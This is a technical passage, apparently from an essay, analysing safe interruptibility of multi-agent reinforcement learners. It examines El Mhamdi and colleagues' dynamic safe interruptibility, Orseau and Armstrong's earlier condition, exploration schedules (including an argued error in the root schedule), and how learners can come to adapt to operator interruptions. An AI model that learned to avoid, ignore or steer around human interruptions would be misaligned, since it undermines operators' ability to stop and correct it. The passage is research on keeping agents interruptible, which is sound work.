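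Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa removes this dependence by drawing the next action from the base policy, and El Mhamdi and colleagues accept it as neutral. Safe Sarsa is still on-policy in a limited sense, because it learns the value of the base policy, including its random exploration.

Neutrality is neither necessary nor always sufficient for the second condition. In a game with a discount factor of 0, the next action drops out of Sarsa's target, so joint-action learners that use ordinary Sarsa meet the condition even though the rule isn't neutral. The definition of a neutral rule takes the joint action as given, even for agents that cannot see it. Independent Q-learning therefore counts as neutral, but it failed the second condition in the example above. For a single agent, the joint action is just the agent's own action, and El Mhamdi and colleagues show that a neutral rule is sufficient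 in that case as long as exploration continues.

### What follows from the definition

El Mhamdi and colleagues draw three consequences from the definition. The first, that interruptions do not prevent exploration, simply restates the first condition.

The second is that each agent learns the same thing from any single experience as it would if no agent could be interrupted. In the example of the two cars, suppose Bob's car comes close in some state while Adam's car keeps its speed. In a system that meets the definition, Bob's car would learn the same thing about that combination of actions as it would if Adam had no brake pedal. The guarantee covers each step but not the whole sequence of steps, since Adam's braking affects which situations the cars get into.

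The third consequence concerns where learning can come to rest. A table is a fixed point of the learning rule if updates leave it unchanged on average:

$$Q_{\mathrm{eq}}(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^{(i)}_{t+1}(x,a) \,\big|\, Q_t = Q_{\mathrm{eq}},\, x,\, a,\, \theta\bigr] \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and action } a.$$

Under the second condition, the distribution of the next table does not depend on θ. Its average therefore doesn't depend on θ either, and neither do the equation's solutions. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the agents will not converge to equilibria that were impossible without interruptions.

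The definition rules out settling at the Q-values that the two independent learners reached in the matching game when the operator forced both of them. Those values are not a fixed point of the uninterrupted game, because they would start to change as soon as the interruptions stopped.

The conclusion is about fixed points, not which one the agents reach, as El Mhamdi and colleagues note. Interruptions can cause the agents to update some state-action pairs more often than others, especially if the interruptions tend to push them towards particular states. If there are several possible equilibria, this may bias the Q-values towards one of them. An operator could even do this deliberately without violating the definition.

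### Does either condition imply the other?

A reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, asked whether the new condition implies the 2016 one, is implied by it, or neither. The main text of the published paper doesn't address the question, and ends by referring readers to a section of "Additional remarks" in the supplement.

Neither implies the other, and a single learner is enough to show this. The examples that follow are new and come from neither paper.

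A rule that never changes the table can satisfy the 2017 definition but fail the 2016 one. The next table is always the same as the current one, whatever θ is, so the rule meets the second condition. It also meets the first if the agent follows an ε-greedy policy with a suitable exploration rate. But the agent learns nothing. If its initial table prefers an action with reward 0 over one with reward 1, its base policy will prefer the worse action forever, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the gap to the best policy approaches 10.

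Also requiring that the agent learn the best policy when nobody interrupts it would not be enough to fix the definition. Suppose the warehouse task has one state and a discount factor of 0, carrying gives a reward of 1 and sorting 0.6, and the operator calls for sorting at every step. The agent uses Q-learning, with initial Q-values of 0 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. From step 3 on, let $\varepsilon_t = 1/\log t$ and $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log t$, a form that El Mhamdi and colleagues give as an example of a suitable choice. The learning rate at step $t$ is $1/t$.

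As long as the agent rates sorting higher, it tries carrying only when it disobeys and explores, and then half the time, which gives a probability of $1/(2\log^2 t)$ at step $t$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent tries carrying infinitely often, and the system meets both conditions. But each try moves the Q-value by only a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining distance. The learning rates applied to carrying have an expected sum of

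$$\sum_{t\ge 3} \frac{1}{2\,t\log^2 t} \approx 0.5,$$

which is too small to ensure that its value ever rises from 0 to above 0.6. With positive probability, the agent prefers sorting forever. Without interruptions, the corresponding sum has $\log t$ in place of $\log^2 t$ and is infinite, so the agent eventually comes to prefer carrying, although very slowly. The interruptions thus change what the agent ends up doing, even though they don't change what it learns from any single step.

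Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for Q-learning avoids this problem by assuming that the learning rates for each table entry have an infinite sum. A common way to ensure this is to count the updates of each entry separately and use a learning rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th. But this conflicts with the literal wording of the second condition. In a game with random rewards and no discounting, a Q-value of 0.5 might be the average of two rewards or of four. A further reward of 1 would move it to 0.67 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, and how likely each case is depends on how often past interruptions kept the agent away from that entry. The simplest repair is to add the update counts to the quantities that the condition holds fixed. This seems to be in the spirit of the definition, since El Mhamdi and colleagues treat the learning rate as a parameter that they usually leave out of the notation.

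The implication also fails in the other direction. Suppose an agent adds θ to every reward for its first 1,000 steps, which violates the second condition, and then switches to ordinary Q-learning. With an old value of 0.5, a reward of 0, a best next value of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new value during those steps is 0.54 if θ is 0 and 0.63 if θ is 0.9. But Q-learning converges from any initial table, so the first 1,000 steps don't affect the Q-values in the limit. Under Orseau and Armstrong's assumptions, the agent's base policy becomes optimal, and it satisfies the 2016 condition.

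An agent that starts with Sarsa and changes to Q-learning after 1,000 steps would give the same result, and a designer might build one. The older condition allows any distortion that disappears in the long run, while the 2017 condition forbids distortions from the first update on. The difference matters if people use agents that are still learning, as in the car example. Bob's car could satisfy the older condition and still tailgate for its first thousand trips.

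## Keeping exploration going when every agent can be interrupted

The first condition of the 2017 definition requires θ to approach 1 while exploration continues forever. So if an operator interrupts at every step, the agents must keep ignoring some interruptions forever, but less and less often.

### How slowly θ has to rise

The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, determines how rare these exceptions may become. If the probabilities of an event at each step add up to a finite total, the event almost surely happens only finitely many times. If the total is infinite, the event almost surely happens infinitely often, provided that the probability at each step is conditional on everything that happened before it. The simplest version of this second half requires independent events, but a learning agent's steps depend on its earlier ones, so Orseau and Armstrong use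 an extended version from Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*.

For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. An agent that ignores the $n$th interruption with probability $1/n^2$ will therefore ignore fewer than two in total on average, even though θ never reaches 1.

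For a single agent, Orseau and Armstrong propose a schedule that depends on $n$, the number of times the agent has visited the current state, counting this visit:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad 1-\theta = \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. In the worst case, the operator interrupts at every visit, and the action in question is neither the forced one nor the one the agent prefers. The agent then takes it only if it ignores the interruption, explores, and happens to draw that action. With $k$ actions to choose from, the chance is $cc'/(kn)$, and these chances have an infinite sum. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, the agent can expect to try the action 2.6 times in its first 100 visits and 7.2 times in its first million.

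Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule based on the time step $t$, with $\varepsilon = c/\log t$ and $1-\theta = c'/\log t$, where log is the natural logarithm.

Exploring more allows θ to rise faster. Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent originally started a bout of exploration with probability $1/t$. They calculate that θ could then rise only as $1 - 1/\log\log t$, so the agent would still ignore 38% of interruptions at step one million. They therefore raise the exploration probability to about $1/\sqrt{t}$, which lets θ rise as $1 - 1/\log t$, and the agent ignores only 7% of interruptions at that step.

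### Theorem 1 and its root schedule

El Mhamdi and colleagues call a sequence of exploration rates compatible with interruptions if it falls to 0 and there is a θ for which the agents explore forever, with or without interruptions. Read literally, this allows θ to be 0 throughout, but they presumably mean a θ that rises to 1, because their definition of dynamic safe interruptibility requires it. Their Theorem 1 gives two compatible choices of ε for $m$ agents, each with an example of θ:

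- **Root schedule:** $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt[m]{n}$ and $1-\theta = c'/\sqrt[m]{n}$.
- **Logarithmic schedule:** $\varepsilon = c/\log t$ and $1-\theta = c'/\log t$.

The theorem holds for any learning rule, as long as the agents follow ε-greedy policies. The logarithmic schedule is correct, but θ in the root schedule is wrong.

The $m$-th root makes sense if nobody interrupts the agents. They may all have to explore in the same step to produce a particular joint action, and they all explore together with probability $\varepsilon^m = c^m/n$. With $|A|$ joint actions, the chance of exploring that particular one is $c^m/(n|A|)$, and the sum of these probabilities over all visits is infinite.

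If the operator interrupts every agent at every visit, however, each agent also has to ignore its own interruption. In the worst case, no agent's part of the joint action is the one it prefers or the one the operator forces on it, and the chance at the $n$th visit is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\,\varepsilon^m(1-\theta)^m = \frac{(cc')^m}{|A|\,n^2}.$$

These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agents almost surely stop trying the joint action eventually. Another sign of an error is that the root schedule doesn't reduce to Orseau and Armstrong's schedule for $m = 1$, because it sets ε and $1-\theta$ to a constant over $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$.

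With two agents, two actions each and constants of 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/16, 1/36 and so on. They sum to $\pi^2/24$, so the expected total number of tries is about 0.41.

To see what this can cost, take the matching game in which matching on 0 pays 1 and matching on 1 pays 2. Two joint-action learners start with a Q-value of 1 for matching on 0 and 0 for everything else, and the operator always forces both to play 0. Until they first match on 1, both prefer 0, so the worst case applies at every step. The probability that they never match on 1 is

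$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{36}\right)\cdots = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

In about 64% of runs, the agents never find out that the other arrangement pays twice as much.

Exploration can end even if the operator interrupts only one agent. If the operator always interrupts one of the two agents, the worst-case chance is $1/(4n^{1.5})$, and the expected number of tries over all time is still only 0.65. With $m$ agents, always interrupting one makes the chance proportional to $1/n^{1+1/m}$, which always has a finite sum. Because $n$ counts visits to each state separately, an operator who always stops a robot at the edge of a cliff, and nowhere else, could end exploration in that state.

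However, the root schedule works if the operator regularly leaves all the agents uninterrupted. If there is at least a 1% chance at every visit that nobody is interrupted, the chance of a given joint action in the two-agent example is at least $0.01/(4n)$, and the sum is infinite again. The mistake matters only if the operator is persistent, but the 2017 definition covers every initiation function, including one that calls for an interruption at every step.

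In the appendix to their preprint, El Mhamdi and colleagues start from the correct expression, $\varepsilon^m(1-\theta)^m/|A|$, but evaluate $\varepsilon^m(1-\theta)^m$ as $\sqrt[m]{cc'}/n$, when it equals $(cc')^m/n^2$ under their schedule. They state the same schedule in the published version. The three reviewers didn't mention the problem, though one wrote that the paper's light formalism made the appendix harder to check and left the reviewer less than fully confident in the results.

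### Two ways to repair the root schedule

One fix is to use the $2m$-th root for both quantities, so that $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt[2m]{n}$ and $1-\theta = c'/\sqrt[2m]{n}$. The worst-case chance is then $(cc')^m/(|A|\,n)$, which has an infinite sum over $n$. For one agent, this is the 2016 schedule.

The other repair keeps the published ε and makes θ approach 1 more slowly, with $1-\theta = c'/(\log n)^{1/m}$ from the third visit on and θ = 0 before that. The chance at visit $n$ is then $(cc')^m/(|A|\,n\log n)$. The sum of these chances over all visits is also infinite, but it grows so slowly that, in the two-agent example, the expected number of tries reaches 1 after about 80,000 visits and 2 after about $10^{268}$.

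Since a suitable θ exists, El Mhamdi and colleagues are right that their ε is compatible with interruptions, and only their example of θ is wrong. The second repair also works more generally. If a series of positive terms has an infinite sum, dividing each term by the running total leaves the sum infinite. So whenever the chances $\varepsilon^m/|A|$ add up to infinity over the visits to a state, there is a θ that rises to 1 and preserves exploration in that state.

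The table compares the schedules' worst cases for two agents with two actions each and constants of 1. It assumes a game with a single state, so the number of visits to that state equals the number of time steps.

| Schedule | ε at visit one million | Interruptions each agent ignores at that visit | Expected tries of a given joint action in a million visits | Expected tries over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
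| Root schedule as published | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| $2m$-th root for both | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.6 | infinite |
| Published ε, slower θ | 0.1% | 27% | 1.05 | infinite |
| Logarithmic schedule | 7.2% | 7.2% | 11 | infinite |

Keeping the published ε seems a poor choice for an operator, because each agent would still ignore more than a quarter of interruptions after a million visits. The $2m$-th root repair looks better for two agents, but it gets worse as the number of agents grows. With five agents, each would still act at random a quarter of the time, and ignore a quarter of its interruptions, at the millionth visit.

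Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster than in their schedules without losing the convergence guarantees. For exploration alone, the Borel–Cantelli lemma shows that it can. A single agent could use $1-\theta = 1/n$ with $\varepsilon = 1/\log n$ and still explore infinitely often, because the sum of $1/(n\log n)$ is infinite. At the millionth visit, it would ignore an interruption with probability one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under their square-root schedule.

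With $m$ agents, the limit is tighter. However much they explore, the sum of $(1-\theta)^m$ over visits has to be infinite, so $1-\theta$ can't keep shrinking much faster than $1/\sqrt[m]{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits. At that rate, with two agents, each ignores 0.1% of interruptions at the millionth visit. With five agents, each ignores 6.3%.

### The logarithmic schedule and its cost

The logarithmic schedule needs no repair. In a game with one state, the worst-case chance of a given joint action at step $t$ is

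$$\frac{(cc')^m}{|A|\,(\log t)^{2m}}.$$

Any fixed power of $\log t$ grows more slowly than $t$, so these chances eventually exceed $1/t$, and their sum is infinite for any number of agents.

With several states, one also has to show that the agents keep returning to each of them. El Mhamdi and colleagues adapt Orseau and Armstrong's proof. Let $M$ be a number of steps such that the agents could get from any state to any other in at most $M$ steps on average, if they chose their actions to get there. By Markov's inequality, they would then arrive in less than $2M$ steps with a probability of at least one half. The agents can also get there by chance, if for $2M$ steps they all ignore their interruptions, explore, and draw the right actions. They must then do the same for one more step to take the required joint action. The probability of all this is at least a constant divided by $(\log t)^{m(4M+2)}$,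 which again has an infinite sum.

Both proofs make the constant too large because they leave out part of the probability of drawing the right action at each step of the path. The conclusion still holds, since the missing factor doesn't change with time. The bound counts only steps in which no agent follows its interruption policy, so it also applies to independent learners that discard all other steps.

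The guarantee says very little about how long exploration takes. With two agents and $M = 5$, the lower bound at step one million is below $10^{-50}$. The real chance would normally be far higher, since the agents' ordinary behaviour also moves them between states. But even in a game with one state, where the agents don't have to travel, the worst-case chance falls steeply as the number of agents rises. These are the figures at step one million with two actions per agent and constants of 1:

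| Agents | Worst-case chance of a given joint action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 380 |
| 2 | 1 in 146,000 (about 7 in a million) |
| 3 | 1 in 56 million |
| 4 | 1 in 21 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 8 trillion (about 1 in $10^{13}$) |

Each additional agent divides the chance by about 380. A factor of 2 comes from the doubling of joint actions, and the rest comes from requiring one more agent to ignore its interruption and explore at the same moment. Five agents would need about $2 \times 10^{17}$ steps for the expected number of tries to reach 1, which would take about seven million years at a thousand steps per second.

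Even without interruptions, the chance at step one million would be just 1 in 16 million, because all five agents would have to explore at once. Interruptions lower it by a further factor of about 500,000.

El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules converge very slowly, because they designed them for an operator who tries to interrupt all agents at every step. They suggest that faster rates may be used in practice. That is reasonable if the operator rarely intervenes, but they don't say how rarely or how much faster the rates could be. One reviewer asked for synthetic experiments to show how much better the exploration scheme could do in practice, but the main text of the published paper contains none.

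Another way to reduce the cost would be to drop El Mhamdi and colleagues' assumption that each agent is interrupted independently. If the designers gave all the agents the same random seed, the agents would ignore interruptions and explore in the same steps, while still drawing their actions separately. The worst-case chance would then be $\varepsilon(1-\theta)/|A|$ for any number of agents. For five agents on the logarithmic schedule, that is about 1 in 6,000 at step one million, compared with 1 in 8 trillion without the shared seed.

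The drawback of a shared seed is that all the agents would ignore an interruption together. If an operator tries to stop all five agents at step one million and their draws are independent, at least one will ignore the interruption about 31% of the time, but all five almost never will. With a shared seed, all five would ignore it in 7% of attempts.

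## Learners that see everyone's actions

In the matching game, agent a's Q-values went wrong because a observed b's forced actions only through their effect on the rewards. A joint-action learner also records b's actions, so it attributes each reward to the right pair of actions. In their Theorem 2, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove more generally that joint-action learners satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility if their learning rule is neutral and their exploration rate is compatible with interruptions.

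### The proof

The first condition, infinite exploration, follows from the assumption about ε. The theorem requires only some θ that rises to 1 and keeps exploration going, so the error in the published root schedule doesn't affect the theorem.

For the second condition, suppose the agents are in state $s$ and take the joint action $a$. Let $\tilde Q$ stand for the current tables of all the agents, and let $q$ be a possible new value for agent $i$'s entry for $s$ and $a$. The proof splits the probability of reaching $q$ according to the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ that might follow:

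$$P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}(s,a)=q \mid \tilde Q,s,a,\theta_t\bigr)=\sum_{r,\,s'} P\bigl(F(s,a,r,s',\tilde Q)=q \mid \tilde Q,s,a,r,s',\theta_t\bigr)\; P\bigl(r,s' \mid \tilde Q,s,a,\theta_t\bigr).$$

The first factor is the probability that the learning rule $F$ produces $q$ from a given experience. With Q-learning, it is 1 for the value that the update formula gives and 0 for every other value. A neutral rule does not use θ, so this factor does not depend on θ.

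The second factor is the probability of a particular reward and next state, which in a Markov game depends only on the state and the joint action. Interruptions change which joint action the agents take, but this probability is already conditioned on that action, so it doesn't depend on θ either. The sum can therefore be written without θ. The update changes only one entry of the table, so the distribution of the whole table is also independent of θ.

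For example, suppose the reward when both agents play 0 is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, an entry of 0.5 rises to 0.55 with probability 0.8 and falls to 0.45 with probability 0.2. These probabilities are the same whether both agents chose 0 themselves or an operator forced them to. The learners don't need an interruption flag, because it would add no information about the outcome.

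The argument relies on the agents seeing the full state, which El Mhamdi and colleagues assume throughout. Suppose a road is icy half the time, the state doesn't record this, and braking gives a reward of 0.4 on a dry road and 0 on ice. A car whose base policy brakes 5% of the time, regardless of ice, would value braking at 0.2. If a passenger who can see the ice forces the car to brake only on ice, with probability θ = 0.9, about 95% of the braking happens on ice, and the estimate falls to about 0.02. The estimate falls even though the car's actions are recorded correctly, because the interruptions depend on the ice, which the state leaves out.

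### A single agent, and the same agent in company

The theorem implies the earlier single-agent result that a neutral rule is enough as long as exploration continues. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude from the two results that a system of joint-action learners satisfies the definition if each agent does.

That holds for Q-learning, but not for every rule that is safe for one agent. Safe Sarsa draws the agent's own next action from its base policy, but a joint-action learner also needs the other agents' next actions, and it sees only what they actually did. Suppose a and b have just matched in the matching game, the discount factor is now 0.9, and a's Q-values are 1 for matching and 0 for differing. Both base policies prefer 0, but the operator calls for b to play 1 next. Ignoring exploration, a's target is 1 if b obeys and 1.9 if it doesn't, so the update depends on θ. To avoid this, every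 agent would have to announce the action its base policy would have chosen.

### What joint-action learning costs

The theorem requires every agent to know exactly which actions all the others took. Claus and Boutilier note that this assumption is often unrealistic and describe a more general model in which each agent receives an observation that is only statistically related to the joint action.

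Even a modest error rate weakens the guarantee. Suppose a misreads b's action one time in ten. In the matching game, if b plays 0 with probability 0.95, a's entry for "both played 0" settles at 0.99, close to the true value of 1. If an operator forces b to play 1 and θ is 0.9, b plays 0 in only 9.5% of steps. More than half of a's observations of b playing 0 are then misreadings, so the entry settles at 0.49.

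The tables are also large. With ten agents and five actions each, every agent needs $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 entries per state, while an independent learner needs 5. At four bytes per entry, a game with 1,000 states would take about 39 gigabytes per agent. Even acting at random, the agents would have to visit a state about 163 million times on average to try every joint action there once. Neural networks can replace the tables, and many deep-learning systems use a centralised critic that sees all the agents' actions during training, but the theorem covers only tables.

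### Choosing actions from protected Q-values

Theorem 2's guarantee covers the Q-values, but not how agents use them to choose actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave that question open, but suggest that in a cooperative game with a single equilibrium, each agent can play its part in the joint action it rates highest. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents need some way to coordinate, since one may aim for both to play 0 while the other aims for both to play 1.

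In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, agents achieved this coordination by predicting each other's behaviour. Their penalty game has two best joint actions worth 10 each, and the agents lose 10 if one aims for the first and the other for the second. Agents that assumed their partner would always match their choice did badly. Agents that weighted this assumption by how likely a match was, based on the partner's past actions, reached one of the best joint actions every time. Claus and Boutilier describe these experiments as preliminary.

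But forecasts of this kind depend on θ again. Suppose agent a has learned the correct joint Q-values for the matching game, 1 for matching and 0 for differing, and an operator forces agent b to play 1 with θ = 0.9. Agent a sees b play 0 in 9.5% of steps, so it values its own action 0 at 0.095 and action 1 at 0.905. The independent learner had the same values, and agent a likewise switches to action 1, even though its joint Q-values are correct.

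Recovery can also take as long as it does for independent learners. After the operator forces a to play 0 and b to play 1 for 1,000 steps, it takes about 900 steps. Claus and Boutilier call this slow revision of beliefs the key drawback of joint-action learners, and report that forecasts based only on recent history worked considerably better in early tests. With a window of 100 steps, a would change its forecast after about 48 steps, and it would also respond sooner to new interruptions.

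The cars on the narrow road show that a more accurate forecast can make the problem worse. With the earlier numbers, and treating the distance as something Bob's car chooses in each step, the car has four Q-values:

| | Adam's car keeps its speed | Adam's car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's car keeps a safe distance | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bob's car drives close behind | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Keeping a safe distance is better by 0.2 in both columns, so Bob's car never tailgates if it uses the same forecast of how often Adam's car brakes for both distances. If it instead learns that Adam's car brakes half the time when Bob's car keeps a safe distance and never when Bob's car is close, it values a safe distance at 0.7 and tailgating at 0.8. Claus and Boutilier's learners use a single forecast, but Claus and Boutilier acknowledge in a footnote that other agents' choices may well be correlated with the learner's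 own.

Some methods also estimate the other agents' current strategies from their observed actions. Tesauro's *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* introduced one such method, Hyper-Q, which El Mhamdi and colleagues cite as an example of anticipating an opponent. Hyper-Q learns the value of playing each of its own strategies against each of theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, even a coarse grid of strategies required 105,625 entries, while a joint-action learner needs 9. Hyper-Q can learn and exploit regularities in how an opponent's strategy changes over time, which would include an operator's habits.

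### Extending the second condition

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose extending their definition so that the second condition applies to every quantity the policy depends on, not only the Q-values. They don't work out this extension, and the condition as written seems too weak for the purpose.

For a joint-action learner, the second condition takes the joint action as given. Suppose agent a counts how often agent b has played 0, and the current count is held fixed along with the Q-tables. Whatever θ is, the count goes up by one if b plays 0 and stays the same if b plays 1. The count therefore satisfies the condition, even though the forecast based on it led a to adapt to the interruptions. The forecast depends on how often b plays each action, whereas the Q-value of a joint action doesn't depend on how often the agents take it.

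One solution is to hold only the agent's own action fixed when testing quantities that describe other agents. The probability that the count goes up is then the probability that b plays 0, which depends on θ, so the count fails the test, as intended.

A forecast that counts only the steps in which nobody was interrupted would pass, but it requires an interruption flag. In the matching game, agent a would then correctly estimate that b's base policy plays 0 with probability 0.95, and would keep playing 0. While the operator kept forcing b to play 1, the two agents would match only 14% of the time, compared with 86% if a switched to 1. Like the warehouse robot, agent a gives up reward during the interruptions so that it will behave properly when they end.

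### Nash-Q and minimax

In games where the agents' interests conflict, ordinary Q-learning is neutral but can learn the wrong values. Its target uses the highest entry in the next state, so a joint-action learner assumes that everyone will do what suits it best. In the zero-sum version of the matching game, a is rewarded for matching and b for differing. If the game is repeated with a discount factor of 0.9, a's entries converge to 10 for matching and 8 for differing, and b's to 10 for differing and 8 for matching, because each agent's updates assume that it will win every future round. The equilibrium values are 1 for the action that wins the current round and −1 for the one that loses it.

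El Mhamdi and colleagues recommend two other neutral rules for such games. Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed, assumes that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their current Q-values. Minimax Q-learning, from Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, values a state by what the agent can guarantee itself there against the worst possible opponent:

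$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{o}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o),$$

where $a$ is the agent's own action, $o$ the opponent's, and $\pi$ the probabilities with which the agent chooses among its actions. The target is then $r+\gamma V(s')$, and the agent plays the maximising $\pi$ except when it explores.

Nash-Q requires each agent to know the others' Q-values, because it uses everyone's values to compute an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the same of Littman's minimax Q-learning, but in that algorithm an agent uses only its own Q-table and the opponent's observed actions, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

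The published paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues, unlike the preprint, ends with a case for minimax. They argue that because a minimax agent prepares for the worst case, the other agents' actions don't affect how it chooses. Minimax would also pass the extended condition, because the policy depends only on the agent's own Q-values. It gives the right answer for the cars too. In the worst case for Bob's car, Adam's car brakes, and keeping a safe distance earns 0.4 while tailgating earns 0.2. These values don't depend on how often Adam brakes or why.

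However, minimax ignores the possibility of cooperation. In the matching game, a minimax agent plays 0 and 1 with equal probability because this guarantees it an average reward of 0.5. Two such agents match half the time, although a coordinated pair could match every time. Minimax is therefore a poor choice for the game that El Mhamdi and colleagues use to show that independent learners fail.

Other agents' actions can affect a minimax learner's policy before it converges. Littman trained a minimax learner for a million steps on a simplified game of soccer, once against an opponent that moved at random and once against another minimax learner. Against a hand-written opponent, the first policy won 48.1% of its games and the second won 53.7%. The training opponent should make no difference in the limit, so he concluded that the algorithm had probably not converged. A stronger opponent leads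 the learner to practise in more important situations. An operator who overrides the opponent during training could also change which situations the learner practises in.

### How an operator can still choose the equilibrium

The operator's influence on which equilibrium the agents reach, which the definition allows, is easy to calculate in the matching game with a reward of 1. Suppose two joint-action learners start with all Q-values at 0, have a learning rate of 0.1, and play their parts in the joint action they rate highest. An operator forces both to play 0, and they obey for ten steps. The entry for (0,0) rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and after ten steps to

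$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

The entry for (1,1) is still 0, so both agents now prefer (0,0). If the operator had forced them to play 1 instead, the entry for (1,1) would be 0.65 and the entry for (0,0) would be 0. Every update satisfies the definition, but the action the operator forces determines which equilibrium the agents prefer.

The agents are likely to keep preferring (0,0). With ε fixed at 0.1, they play it in about 90% of the following steps and (1,1) in 0.25%, so the entry for (1,1) has almost no chance of catching up. The preference also depends on the starting values. If all entries had started at 2, the same ten steps would have lowered (0,0) to 1.35, and the agents would have preferred every other pair to it.

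If the outcomes are not equally good, how long the operator's influence lasts depends on how the agents choose actions. Suppose that matching on 1 gives a reward of 2, and the operator again forces both agents to play 0 for ten steps, with all entries starting at 0. Agents that aim for the highest-rated pair will play (0,0) at first. After they try (1,1) seven times, its entry reaches 1.04 and overtakes the entry for (0,0), which can't exceed 1. With ε at 0.1, those seven tries take about 2,800 steps on average.

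Agents that rely on forecasts of each other's actions can stay with the worse pair much longer. If each expects the other to play 0 with probability 0.95, then playing 0 has an expected reward of 0.95 and playing 1 only 0.1, even when both know that matching on 1 gives twice the reward of matching on 0. Claus and Boutilier describe this situation in games without interruptions, and note that ordinary exploration gives the agents only a small and shrinking probability of switching to the better pair.

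Nash-Q can also fail to converge in games with several equilibria. In Hu and Wellman's experiments with two grid games, it converged consistently in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three sets.

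## Learners that see only their own actions, and the pruning of interrupted steps

Independent learners don't need the joint-action learner's large table or its view of every agent's actions, but they can't tell when a reward changed because an operator interrupted another agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that independent Q-learners can therefore fail to meet the 2017 definition of dynamic safe interruptibility, even though Q-learning is a neutral rule and exploration continues. They then prove that a signal reporting interruptions is enough to restore the guarantee.

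### Theorem 3

The proof uses the matching game with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0. At every step, the operator calls for a to play 0 and b to play 1. Consider a step in which a plays 0 and b's table rates action 1 higher. If the agents match, a's Q-value for action 0 moves to

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,Q^{(a)}_t(0)+\alpha,$$

and otherwise it moves to $(1-\alpha)\,Q^{(a)}_t(0)$. They match only if b plays 0. The operator is forcing b to play 1, and b prefers 1 anyway, so b has to ignore the interruption, explore, and then draw 0 from its two actions. The chance of this is

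$$P\bigl(Q^{(a)}_{t+1}(0)=q \,\big|\, Q^{(a)}_t,\,Q^{(b)}_t,\,a\text{ plays }0,\,\theta_t\bigr)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta_t).$$

With ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.05 if θ is 0 and 0.005 if θ is 0.9. The tables and a's own action are the same in both cases, so the second condition fails. One counterexample is enough because the definition covers every interruption scheme and every possible table. The drop here is smaller in absolute terms than in the earlier example, where b preferred 0 and the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.095.

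The argument uses almost nothing specific to Q-learning. Let $p$ be the chance that a receives the reward, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the distributions of a's next table after rewards of 1 and 0. Before the reward arrives, the next table has distribution $p\,\mu_1+(1-p)\,\mu_0$. Changing θ changes $p$, so this distribution stays the same only if $\mu_1=\mu_0$. Any rule that meets the second condition in this game using only a's own action and reward must therefore treat both rewards the same way, so a learns nothing about the game. Letting a read b's Q-table wouldn't help, because the second condition already holds both tables fixed.

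Theorem 3 doesn't apply to games in which each agent's reward and next state depend only on the state and its own action. In those games, interrupting one agent can't change what another learns from a given action, so independent Q-learners meet the definition of dynamic safe interruptibility.

### Whether equilibrium play is lost as well

According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, Claus and Boutilier showed that Q-values do not converge in simple games but that agents still play equilibria with probability 1 in the limit. El Mhamdi and colleagues also argue, from Theorem 3, that interrupted independent learners lose even this weak form of convergence.

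The first part overstates what Claus and Boutilier found. They write that the convergence of Q-values is not guaranteed when several agents learn at once, which is weaker than showing that it fails. In their own experiment with the matching game, the Q-values did settle, close to 10 for the actions the agents ended up playing and close to 0 for the others. Their theorem is that the probability of equilibrium play approaches 1, and they support it with an argument they describe as somewhat informal. It has four conditions:

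- The learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.
- Each agent samples each of its actions infinitely often.
- Every action always has a non-zero probability.
- The probability that an agent takes an action other than the one it rates best falls to zero.

If an operator keeps forcing agent a to play 0 while a prefers 1, the last condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. That alone doesn't show that equilibrium play stops.

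Theorem 3 doesn't show it either, because it concerns a single update. Suppose the operator forces only b, and always to play 1. The probability of a's next update depends on θ just as before, but the probability that both agents end up playing 1 approaches 1 as θ rises and ε falls. Both agents playing 1 is an equilibrium, so the second condition fails and equilibrium play is preserved.

In the proof's set-up, the operator forces a to 0 and b to 1. Equilibrium play then disappears, but trivially, because the agents play this mismatched pair with probability at least $\theta^2$, which approaches 1. The same would happen with joint-action learners or with agents that never learned.

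The agents' behaviour without interruptions is more informative. In the earlier long-run calculation for this game, a's base policy comes to prefer 1 and b's comes to prefer 0, so the pair would still be mismatched when the interruptions stopped. The claim is therefore correct for independent learners in this game, but it follows from their long-run behaviour and not from Theorem 3.

### The interruption flag

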